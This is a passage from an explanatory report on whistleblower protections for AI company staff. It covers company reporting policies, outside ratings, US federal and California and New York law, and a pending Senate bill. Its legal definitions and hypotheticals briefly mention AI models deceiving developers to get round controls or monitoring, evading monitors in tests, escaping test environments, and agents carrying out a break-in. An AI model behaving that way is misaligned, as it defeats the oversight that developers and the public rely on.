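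The value of a channel for reporting broken commitments depends on what the company has committed to. Anthropic once promised to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.0 of the framework replaced this with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do. An employee who saw the company press ahead could have reported a clear breach under the old terms, but would now have to argue that it had not properly considered a pause.

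Most safety frameworks have this problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The paper found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

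The median score for governance, which includes how a company encourages a healthy attitude to risk among its staff, was 20%. Only Anthropic described the role of an executive responsible for risk in detail, while Microsoft mentioned a similar role without explaining it. These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with a short document and an open culture would score low.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

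Google's public code of conduct sets out where employees and contractors can take concerns and forbids retaliation, but Google DeepMind has not published a whistleblowing policy. Meta summarises its whistleblowing policy in its code of conduct but gives the full text only to the people the policy covers. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it is preparing a procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and serious dangers to the public. Reports would ultimately go to its chief AI officer, its director of alignment and risk, and an internal governance team.

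xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its policy is private and applies only to its employees. Its later answers describe a policy limited to violations of the law. The company has also said that staff can tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, but it is not clear how that fits with the policy.

The table compares the five companies. Its entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come largely from those companies' own survey answers, which outsiders can't check against a published policy.

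| Company | Published? | Anonymous reports? | Who receives reports | Covers lawful dangers? | Covers former staff and contractors? | Rules out exit non-disparagement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, with replies | Compliance, which may inform a board committee | Yes, through a review with no deadline | Contractors; former staff only in the EU | Except in mutual agreements |
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its safety framework | Yes | The officer responsible for the framework, among others | Yes | Both, it says | It says it uses none; old mutual agreements stand |
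| Google DeepMind | Code of conduct only | Yes | Several, including legal staff and the board | Yes, it says | Both, through fewer channels | No; clauses may limit public disclosure |
| Meta | Summary only | Yes | Compliance and legal staff; AI executives under the planned procedure | Yes, it says | Both, it says | No; it is enforcing a 2017 agreement |
| xAI | No | Yes, with no stated technical protection | Managers, legal staff and human resources | No | No | No public answer |

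### How outsiders rate the policies

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and survey answers up to 3 June. It scored whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 features, based on an international standard, business guidelines and the EU's whistleblowing directive. A company scored zero on any feature for which there was no information. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0.

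The order of the top three means very little because the institute scored OpenAI and Anthropic mainly on their published policies, but Google on its survey answers. In the 2025 survey, all three said that they fully protect people who go to outsiders, including journalists, when internal channels fail. On the feature closest to this, protection for responsible disclosure to the media, Google scored 10, OpenAI 5 and Anthropic 0, so a company can apparently score higher by answering a survey than by publishing its policy.

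OpenAI's zero for anonymous two-way communication also looks like a mistake. Its policy describes a hotline that lets Compliance reply to anonymous reporters without learning who they are. The 29 features fall into five equally weighted groups, so full marks for this feature would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. The large gap between these companies and xAI is more reliable.

None of the companies scored any points for checking on whistleblowers for a year after an investigation, or for measuring whether its system works. The institute contrasts them with large companies in several industries, including Microsoft and Volkswagen, that publish annual whistleblowing statistics. Such figures would help an AI company's employees decide whether to trust its hotline. For example, if only five of the 200 people who used it last year gave their names, most of them were probably afraid.

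A panel of seven experts also graded each company's overall governance, including its structure and its record with whistleblowers. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing its agreement with Wynn-Williams. The panel finished grading before OpenAI's dismissals in October. One member, Stuart Russell, had endorsed the "Right to Warn" letter, so he was not neutral about what a good policy should contain.

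AIWI examined OpenAI's policy more closely, with help from employment lawyers and whistleblowing scholars. It had sent the company thirteen recommendations on the 2024 version. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly met eight of them, although OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. AIWI called the new version the most comprehensive public policy of any leading AI company, but found no way to appeal and no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. The Future of Life Institute read the same policy differently, giving OpenAI 10 out of 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about executives. AIWI's reading seems closer to the text, which says only that OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a case.

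AIWI nevertheless advises insiders to see a lawyer before they use any company's internal channel for a serious concern. It cites SEC figures that 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of people in documented retaliation cases. The two groups are not fully comparable, because the first includes only people whose cases succeeded, but if they were, reporting internally first would make retaliation about six times as likely. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because managers can't retaliate over a report they don't know about.

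### Talking to outside reviewers

Some companies invite outsiders to check whether they are following their own safety rules. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external review of the company's reports on its models' risks. Employees could use such a review to raise a problem without contacting a regulator or a journalist. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites research suggesting that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. But they may censor themselves for fear of breaching their contracts.

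What employees tell a reviewer probably depends on whether they think their managers will find out. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* recommends that the company appoint a liaison to coordinate with the reviewer, to save time and money. If that person also arranges the interviews, management will know who spoke to the reviewer and when. A reviewer could reduce the problem by interviewing everyone on a team, so no single person stands out. In the cheapest kind of review the paper describes, the reviewer looks only at documents such as organisation charts and published policies, and may never speak to an employee.

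Company policies differ on whether they protect staff who report risks to outside AI safety bodies. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and Google full marks for this protection, and gave OpenAI and Meta zero. After the October dismissals, an OpenAI employee would have good reason to ask for written permission before talking to an evaluator.

An employee also can't rely on the evaluator to warn the public. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators who test a model before release need the company's approval to publish their results, because it wants to protect confidential information. METR has published one such report and said that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI would have the final say over a more damaging report.

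### How far a promise binds the company

OpenAI's policy "strictly prohibits" retaliation, but an employee who suffers retaliation may not be able to sue under the policy. AIWI points out that an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. US technology companies commonly include such disclaimers in at-will contracts. A court may sometimes treat a written policy as part of the employment contract, but usually not if the employee has signed a clear at-will clause.

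The policies also promise little to employees who suffer retaliation. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they had defined penalties for people who retaliate, but neither they nor xAI said their policies specified remedies for the whistleblower, such as compensation or reinstatement. Internal penalties may also do little if the chief executive is the one who retaliates.

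A company can also change a voluntary policy whenever it likes. OpenAI and Anthropic both revised theirs in early 2026, mostly for the better, but either company could later weaken its policy. Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause shows that a company may reconsider a commitment when keeping it becomes burdensome.

A promise to a particular person is harder to withdraw. In a May 2024 memo, OpenAI told individual former employees that it would not enforce their non-disparagement terms. If one of them criticised the company because of that memo and OpenAI sued her, she could argue that she had reasonably relied on it, and a court would probably agree. A former Anthropic employee might be able to make a similar argument from McCandlish's comment on LessWrong, but would be safer with a signed letter.

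Companies' promises about safety can have more legal force than their promises to whistleblowers. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large AI company up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework, though it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. An employee who lost her job after reporting the violation would receive none of the fine and would need a separate law to protect her.

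## What does US law now in force protect?

US law gives AI company employees fairly good protection when they tell a manager or the government that the company has broken the law. It protects them much less when they warn of a danger that doesn't involve breaking the law. New York protects such a warning if the danger is "substantial and specific", while California's AI safety law protects it only when it comes from certain safety staff and concerns a possible catastrophe. None of the main statutes protects an employee who goes to a journalist.

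### Federal law

No single federal statute covers whistleblowers at private companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* lists many separate laws, each with its own rules about who qualifies and how to complain. Some cover a single dangerous industry. One protects railway workers who report a hazardous condition, whether or not it breaks a rule, but Congress has passed nothing similar for AI. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026).

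The two federal laws that AI employees are most likely to hear about both concern fraud. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. OSHA, the federal agency that receives complaints under the act, reproduces its text in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*. The act protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or some other fraud against shareholders. She can report it to a federal agency, Congress, her supervisor or someone at the company with authority to investigate. The act applies only to companies that have registered securities with the SEC or must file reports with it, and to their subsidiaries.

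The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies. But the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the Act's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported a securities violation to the SEC. Someone who tells her manager about the violation, and is fired before she contacts the SEC, has no claim under the Act.

Suppose a researcher finds that a new model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Neither act protects her if she reports only that. Either might protect her if the company had told investors that its tests found no such ability, because she would then be reporting a lie to investors. She would need to say so in her report. If she wrote only about the pathogen, the company could argue that her complaint was about safety, not fraud.

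The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not protect employees for reporting "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety", although three business groups told California legislators in 2025 that it does. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reprints the groups' letter.

A less familiar federal statute comes closer, protecting employees of government contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A nearly identical one covers defence contracts. Employees can report the danger to Congress, an inspector general or a company official responsible for dealing with misconduct, among others. Bommasani and colleagues note that public-sector protections sometimes reach private companies that sell AI to the government. In July 2025 the Department of Defense announced partnerships with Anthropic,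 Google, OpenAI and xAI, so some of their staff may qualify. An engineer working on a military system would have a better claim than someone worried about a consumer chatbot, who might lose because most of the statute concerns misconduct connected with a federal contract and a court could require that connection for dangers too.

### What changes when a company goes public

Anthropic's employees gained the protection of Sarbanes-Oxley when the company listed its shares in November 2026. Before that, an employee who reported a fraud on investors to her manager was protected only under Dodd-Frank, and only if she also reported it to the SEC. Now reporting it to her manager is enough. Employees of Meta and Google already had this protection.

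An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor. If the department has not made a final decision after another 180 days, she can take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. An employer can't use an arbitration clause to keep the case out of court, and she can't sign away her rights in an exit agreement. If she wins, she can get her job back, along with lost pay, interest and legal costs.

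The act also provides for "all relief necessary to make the employee whole", which matters to people who receive much of their pay as equity. A dismissed employee could ask for the value of the unvested units she lost, though the company might argue that she would have left before they vested.

Going public also gives employees more company statements to check against what they know, because a public company has to report regularly on its business and its risks. If the company wrote in a report that it tests every model before release, and an engineer knew that it had skipped the tests for one, she might have a securities violation to report. But a company that frankly tells investors its models could be dangerous has not deceived them, so an engineer who only fears that danger has no such violation to report.

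### State whistleblower laws

California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers employees in every industry. It protects someone who has reasonable cause to believe that her employer has broken a state or federal law and reports it to a government agency, her superior or a colleague with authority to investigate, even if she turns out to be wrong. The state attorney general also runs a hotline that keeps callers' identities confidential during the initial review and passes their information to the appropriate authority.

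The business groups argued that this statute was enough because tying protection to illegal acts gives everyone a clear line. The line is clear, but the statute doesn't protect people who warn about dangers that legislators haven't yet prohibited.

California employees can also sue under a judge-made rule that forbids firing someone in violation of an important public policy. Luskin (2025) argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that this rule already gives AI employees significant rights. It can help, but the worker must find the policy in a constitution, a statute or a regulation. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), California's Supreme Court let an inspector at an aircraft parts maker sue after he objected to shipments of parts that had failed inspection, because he could base his claim on federal air safety rules. AI researchers have had very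 few safety rules on which to base such a claim.

New York's Labor Law section 740 covers dangerous practices even when they are legal. Since 2022 it has protected workers who reasonably believe that an employer's practice poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also covers former employees and many independent contractors. Workers can report the danger to a supervisor or a public body, but they must normally make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body. They can skip that step in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent and serious or when they reasonably believe that the supervisor already knows about it and won't fix it.

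This is close to what Saunders asked the Senate for in 2024. But the New York law generally protects people who work in New York, so it's of little use to an engineer in San Francisco.

### Who has to prove what

Few companies record that they fired someone for making a report, so these cases often depend on who must prove the reason. Under both Sarbanes-Oxley and the California statutes, the worker must first show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

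In a hypothetical case, a researcher reports a danger in March, sends a confidential document to the wrong colleague in April and loses her job in May. The judge finds that the report played some part in the firing, but he also thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have fired her over the document alone. The company would win if it only had to show that this was more likely than not. But it must show this by "clear and convincing" evidence, which means showing that it is highly probable. The researcher wins because 60% doesn't meet that standard.

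In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that workers suing under Sarbanes-Oxley need not prove that their employer intended to retaliate. They still have to show that their report contributed to their firing or other harm, which can be difficult if they reported anonymously. If a manager didn't know or suspect who made the report, it can't have influenced the manager's decision.

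New York's law protects a wider range of warnings but makes it easier for the employer to defend itself. An employer has a defence if it acted on grounds other than the report, and the statute doesn't require clear and convincing evidence of that.

### SB 53: who counts as a covered employee

California's AI safety law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. It applies to any "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

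SB 53 gives special whistleblower rights only to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death, injury or property damage.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
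- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies. A security engineer who protects model weights probably does too. A recruiter doesn't, and neither does an engineer whose only job is to make training run faster. Many people at AI companies do some safety work alongside other duties, and the statute doesn't define how much is enough. Contractors and outside advisers have no rights under this part of the law.

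This list determines whose job qualifies for protection. A separate provision sets out what those people can report, and it covers a danger that has not yet harmed anyone. In its investigation of the law, the San Francisco Public Press seems to have misread the list as a limit on what employees may report. It concluded that, apart from a predicted catastrophe, they have protection only after someone has been hurt.

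### What a covered employee can report

A covered employee can report that the company is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk, if she has reasonable cause to believe it. She can also report a violation of the law's transparency rules, which require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must also report most critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

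These transparency rules also help other employees. Bommasani and colleagues gave the example of a company that breaks its own safety policy without breaking any law. In California, a large developer that does this now breaks the law, so any employee can report it under section 1102.5. SB 53 expressly preserves that right for people who are not covered employees. Luskin finds the clause unclear, but it seems fairly plain that anyone at the company can report a violation of its safety framework, while only covered employees can report a catastrophic danger that violates no rule. These frameworks are often vague, which weakens the right to report violations.

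SB 53's special protections apply only if a covered employee reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Luskin asks whether "attorney general" means California's or the federal one. This matters little, because the US attorney general is a federal authority in any case. Luskin also asks whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, which could determine whether a researcher keeps her job after briefing a senator.

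SB 53 does not include California's Office of Emergency Services among the recipients to whom employees can make protected reports, even though it requires the office to accept incident reports from the public. An employee who told the office about a violation could still rely on Labor Code section 1102.5, but one who reported a danger that broke no law might have no protection. SB 53's list also omits independent evaluators such as METR.

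### The catastrophe threshold

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
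- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an attack that killed 20 people and badly injured 35 would qualify. A chatbot that contributed to 100 suicides over a year would not qualify, because each suicide would be a separate incident. The law also excludes dangers from publicly accessible information and from lawful activities of the federal government. Luskin objects to the second exclusion, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but seriously damaged people's health.

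Tracy Rosenberg of the transparency group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much harm a problem would cause. This overstates the difficulty somewhat, since the employee needs only reasonable cause for her belief and can be wrong about the outcome. The catastrophe doesn't have to be likely either. A 5% chance that a model would help someone kill hundreds of people could well be a material risk. But she still has to estimate the size of a disaster that hasn't happened, and the company can find experts to testify that it would have killed only 30 people.

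Sayidali and colleagues ask whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and warned the government. AI agents carried out that attack, so it fits the second route, but nothing made public suggests damage near the $1 billion threshold. Even a covered employee who predicted exactly what happened would have been protected only if she also had good reason to fear something far worse or could show that OpenAI had violated its framework.

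Most of SB 53's transparency rules concern models above the computing threshold, but its whistleblower rules cover any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes. Once a company has trained one very large model, its safety staff can therefore also warn about its smaller ones.

### The internal channel and the ban on silencing contracts

A large developer must give covered employees a reasonable way to report dangers and violations to the company anonymously. It must update anyone who makes a report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in a given report. This fills a gap in OpenAI's policy, which sets no deadline for reviewing a safety concern.

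An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly founded fear could therefore use the channel correctly and still lose her job if the company worked out who she was.

Developers have to tell covered employees about these rights, through workplace notices or in writing once a year. They also can't make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Luskin notes that the law allows arbitration agreements.

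SB 53 would have done little about OpenAI's old exit agreements. The General Release let former employees give information to state and federal agencies, which is most of what SB 53 requires of such a contract. The release also forbade them to criticise the company in public, and SB 53 doesn't prohibit that restriction.

### What a worker can win

SB 53's strongest remedy is a quick injunction, which a covered employee who suffers retaliation can seek from a judge, such as one reinstating her while the case continues. She has to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the judge must consider whether its conduct would deter her colleagues from speaking up. The company can't suspend the order by appealing. For an employee a few months from a vesting date, quick reinstatement may be worth more than compensation several years later.

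The court can also make the company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. As Luskin points out, SB 53 has no provisions on back pay, compensation, punitive damages or a deadline for suing. An employee can add claims under other California laws to fill some of these gaps, but that makes the case longer and more complicated. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's fines of up to $1 million, and only for violations of the transparency rules, not for retaliation.

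It is too early to know how many people have used the law. The attorney general has to publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year, starting in 2027. The reports themselves are exempt from California's public records law.

### How the bill became narrower

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a broader and more demanding AI safety bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), the bill would have protected whistleblowers at companies building advanced AI and at their contractors, which was one reason Kokotajlo supported it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the "Right to Warn" letter at the start of one of its analyses of the bill. In the parts of Newsom's veto message that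 the committee reprints, he objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, but he didn't criticise its whistleblower terms.

Early drafts of SB 53 also covered contractors, board members and every employee, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments in the first week of September 2025 removed most of them. According to the committee's analysis, removing contractors left outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its flaws) without protection. The same amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and excluded lawful federal activities.

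The public still doesn't know who asked for the narrower definition. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall many of the details. His spokesperson said the talks had included the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave what he called "technical assistance" and later supported the bill.

Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called the narrowing "concerning" and said that the broadest definition is always the most protective. Bommasani and colleagues, writing for a panel of experts appointed by Newsom, said wider coverage might improve accountability but would also cost more, because companies might need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements for outsiders. The San Francisco Public Press overstates this position when it says the panel had recommended protecting all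 employees and contractors.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that if too many people had these rights, more would abuse them, and that companies had legitimate worries about trade secrets and being dragged into public disputes.

SB 53 protects only reports to managers and the government, so the worry about secrets is a weaker objection to it than it would be to a right to speak to the press. The attorney general also has to consider trade secrets before passing a report to anyone else in government. Gandhi's point about unfair use is stronger, because an employee who expects to be fired for poor work could file a report to make her dismissal harder to defend. The requirement of reasonable cause should stop some of these reports. New York accepts similar risks from nearly every worker, and its law has no equivalent of SB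 53's "covered employee."

### New York's RAISE Act and newer state laws

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. An earlier version would have protected employees and contractors and fined companies up to $10,000 for each violation of its whistleblower terms, according to the committee's analysis of SB 53. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the signed act leaves whistleblowers to existing state law.

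The loss may be small, since section 740 already covers contractors and doesn't require the reported risk to be catastrophic. An employee in New York can also use section 740 to report that her company has broken the RAISE Act, once the relevant duties apply. It gives her broader rights to report than SB 53 gives a safety researcher in California, although SB 53 would make it easier for her to prove her case and get a quick injunction.

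California added a law on automated management, SB 947, in the autumn of 2026. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains that SB 947 prevents employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, and bans retaliation against workers who use their rights under the law. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) reports that Newsom signed the ban around the end of September. The law doesn't protect warnings about AI safety, but it does forbid employers to use such a system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against them. A company that used AI to search staff messages for likely whistleblowers, and then dismissed them, would probably break this rule.

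State AI laws may not survive unchanged. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to challenge them in court, and by its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If a court struck down all of SB 53, section 1102.5 would remain, but it would no longer protect employees who report a company's breach of its safety framework as a violation of SB 53.

### An engineer who fears 20 deaths

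The table shows whether each statute would protect a report by a hypothetical engineer who works on training software, outside the safety team. Based on test results she has seen, she reasonably believes that a new model could help someone make a chemical weapon and kill about 20 people. As far as she knows, the company has broken no law and has no relevant federal contract.

| Law | Her manager | The state attorney general | A journalist |
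|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No; she would need to report fraud or an SEC violation at a company the act covers | No; the act lists only federal agencies | No |
| Dodd-Frank | No; she would need to report a securities violation to the SEC | No, for the same reason | No |
| California's section 1102.5 | No, unless she reasonably believes the company broke a law | No, with the same exception | No |
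| SB 53 | No | No | No |
| New York's section 740, if she works there | Yes | Yes, normally after trying to notify the company | No |

She fails SB 53's test because of both her job and the number of deaths. Moving to the safety team would solve only the first problem. Having good reason to expect more than 30 serious injuries in the same attack, as well as the deaths, would solve the second.

In California, an employee with a safety concern may do best to read her company's published safety framework. Suppose the framework promises a chemical weapons test before every release, and she knows the company skipped it for a new model. If the company is a large developer, section 1102.5 would protect her for reporting this to her manager or the attorney general, regardless of how many people she thought might die.

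Even an employee whose concern the law covers would be unwise to take it to a newspaper first. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two Boeing auditors who had lost their jobs after talking to a Seattle newspaper about the company's financial controls. They argued that a news story could bring the information to Congress or a regulator. The court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects only reports to the recipients it lists, which do not include the press.

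## What would the bills before Congress change?

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI. The strongest proposal, the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would protect almost any worker who tells a manager, a regulator or a member of Congress about a serious danger from AI, even if the company has broken no law. It would not protect a worker who tells a journalist.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with five other senators from both parties, and the Senate referred it to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions. BillTrack50 lists Elissa Slotkin as a seventh sponsor and shows no action since the referral. Two California congressmen, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, sponsor a matching bill in the House. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that neither bill had advanced by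 May 2026.

Supporters mostly argue that the government needs what insiders know. Sen. Chris Coons, the bill's main Democratic sponsor, said technology companies know far more about their products' risks than regulators or the public do (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* quotes a letter in which 22 groups wrote that past disclosures were "often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal". Most of the groups campaign for whistleblowers or for stricter rules on technology, and none is an AI company. Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended California's decision to limit SB 53's special rights to certain safety staff, but also endorsed the federal bill, which has no such limit.

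### What an employee could report

The bill protects reports about two things. The first is an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI by theft or other means. AI counts as emerging if it is roughly as capable as the state of the art, or more so. Saunders described such a weakness when he told the Senate that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4. An employee would not have to show that the theft would hurt anyone. But the definition is about people acquiring AI, so it does not obviously cover a model that escapes from a test environment on its own.

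The second is an "AI violation", which can be any breach of federal law connected with AI. This would close a gap left by the Dodd-Frank Act, because an employee of a private company would be protected if she told her manager, but not the SEC, that executives were lying to investors about a model.

An AI violation can also be a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This covers lawful dangers, but the violation is the company's poor response, not the danger itself. Suppose an engineer tells her manager about a danger and is fired the next day. The company could argue that she had reported no violation because it had not yet had time to respond. A court would probably reject this argument, since it would make the bill's protection for internal reports nearly useless. Congress could remove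 the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself, as New York does.

The bill would protect an employee whose warning turned out to be wrong, as long as she reasonably believed it. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, describes the test as one of good faith, but reasonable belief is a stricter standard. Someone who sincerely feared a disaster without good grounds could lose her protection.

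### Who could report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It applies to any business that pays them, regardless of its size or how much computing power it uses. Both a recruiter at Anthropic and a nurse worried about her hospital's diagnostic software would qualify.

Workers could report a problem to a supervisor or to anyone else working for the employer who they reasonably believe can investigate or act on it. They could also go to the attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. A researcher who briefed a senator would therefore have clear protection, which SB 53 does not give her.

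The bill does not mention independent evaluators. OpenAI dismissed Korbak in October 2026 after a dispute over his contacts with METR. Under such a law, he might have argued that METR's investigators were working for OpenAI, which had brought them in. OpenAI could have replied that METR, a separate organisation, was an outsider.

It is also unclear whether the bill would protect employees who report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models. Its staff may understand a technical warning better than anyone else in government, but it works largely through voluntary standards and agreements, so a court might not consider it a regulatory agency. Employees would have many permitted recipients but no guidance on which one could help, so the bill would not solve the problem that Saunders described to the Senate.

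### What makes a danger "substantial and specific"

Congress put this phrase into the law on federal employees in 1978 and kept it in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. Both laws refer to dangers to public health or safety, and the AI bill adds national security.

Judges have interpreted the phrase mainly in disputes between government agencies and their staff. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the federal appeals court that hears most of these cases told judges to consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A danger that could cause harm only in speculative or improbable circumstances does not qualify.

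Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling The Washington Post that she had too few officers. In 2010 the same court held that her warning about thinner patrols and more traffic accidents on a parkway near Washington met the standard. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. Chambers could also rely on a law that protects many disclosures to the press. The AI bill takes its standard from that law but leaves out the protection for disclosures to the press.

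California's SB 53 uses almost the same phrase but adds a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The federal bill has no such minimum, so an employee could report a model that might help criminals shut down a single hospital or cause $200 million of damage to a port.

The bill gives less protection to warnings about dangers that are uncertain or far off. A researcher who warns that increasingly capable models may escape human control within ten years would probably fail the *Chambers* test, even though the outcome would be terrible. She would have a much better case if she reported that a model due for release in three weeks had evaded its monitors in 4 of 50 tests. Many people who asked for a right to warn are worried about uncertain or distant dangers, and they would need more immediate and concrete evidence to be protected.

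The engineer who fears 20 deaths from a chemical weapon currently has no protection in California, even if she tells only her manager. Under the federal bill, she would have a claim if the company fired her for telling her manager, or for taking her test results to the attorney general or a member of Congress after the company released the model anyway.

### What happens after retaliation

The bill would forbid employers from dismissing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting or harassing someone for a protected report. It would also ban discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which would probably prevent a company from excluding a former employee from a tender offer because she had spoken to Congress.

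An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, under rules that Congress wrote for airline workers. The burden of proof is the same as under Sarbanes-Oxley and favours employees. The department can also order the employer to reinstate the employee while the case continues. If the department had made no final decision after 180 days, and the employee had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

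The bill's deadlines could mislead employees. It allows a lawsuit up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after the employee learned the relevant facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. But she has to complain to the department first, and the airline rules allow only 90 days for that. An employee who read about the six years and waited until the fourth month might lose her claim. Sarbanes-Oxley allows 180 days for the complaint, and Congress could easily copy that limit.

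An employee who won would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The bill does not define back pay, which matters at AI companies. Suppose a researcher loses a year of work in which she would have earned $400,000 in salary and $1.6 million in newly vested equity. If back pay means only salary, she would get $800,000 in back pay and could claim the equity as ordinary compensation, for a total of $2.4 million. If back pay includes equity, the equity would be doubled too, and she would get $4 million.

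No contract could waive these rights or require an employee to go to arbitration before using them. The waiver in OpenAI's old General Release would therefore not have affected a claim for retaliation over an AI safety report.

### What the bill would leave alone

The bill protects only reports to the government or within the company, so it would not have given Kokotajlo the freedom he wanted to criticise OpenAI in public. A company could still offer a departing employee money for a promise not to speak to the press, and the employee would have to rely on other laws to challenge the agreement.

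If a contract barred workers from reporting to the government, the bill would make that restriction unenforceable but would not punish the company for writing it. The bill gives no agency a power like the SEC's to fine companies for the wording of their agreements, and it doesn't require employers to tell staff about their rights. Some workers would probably stay silent because of a clause that the bill had made void.

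Sayidali and colleagues consider this the strongest proposal but think it misses some of the pressures on AI insiders. They want Congress to fill three gaps with methods it has already used in other whistleblower laws.

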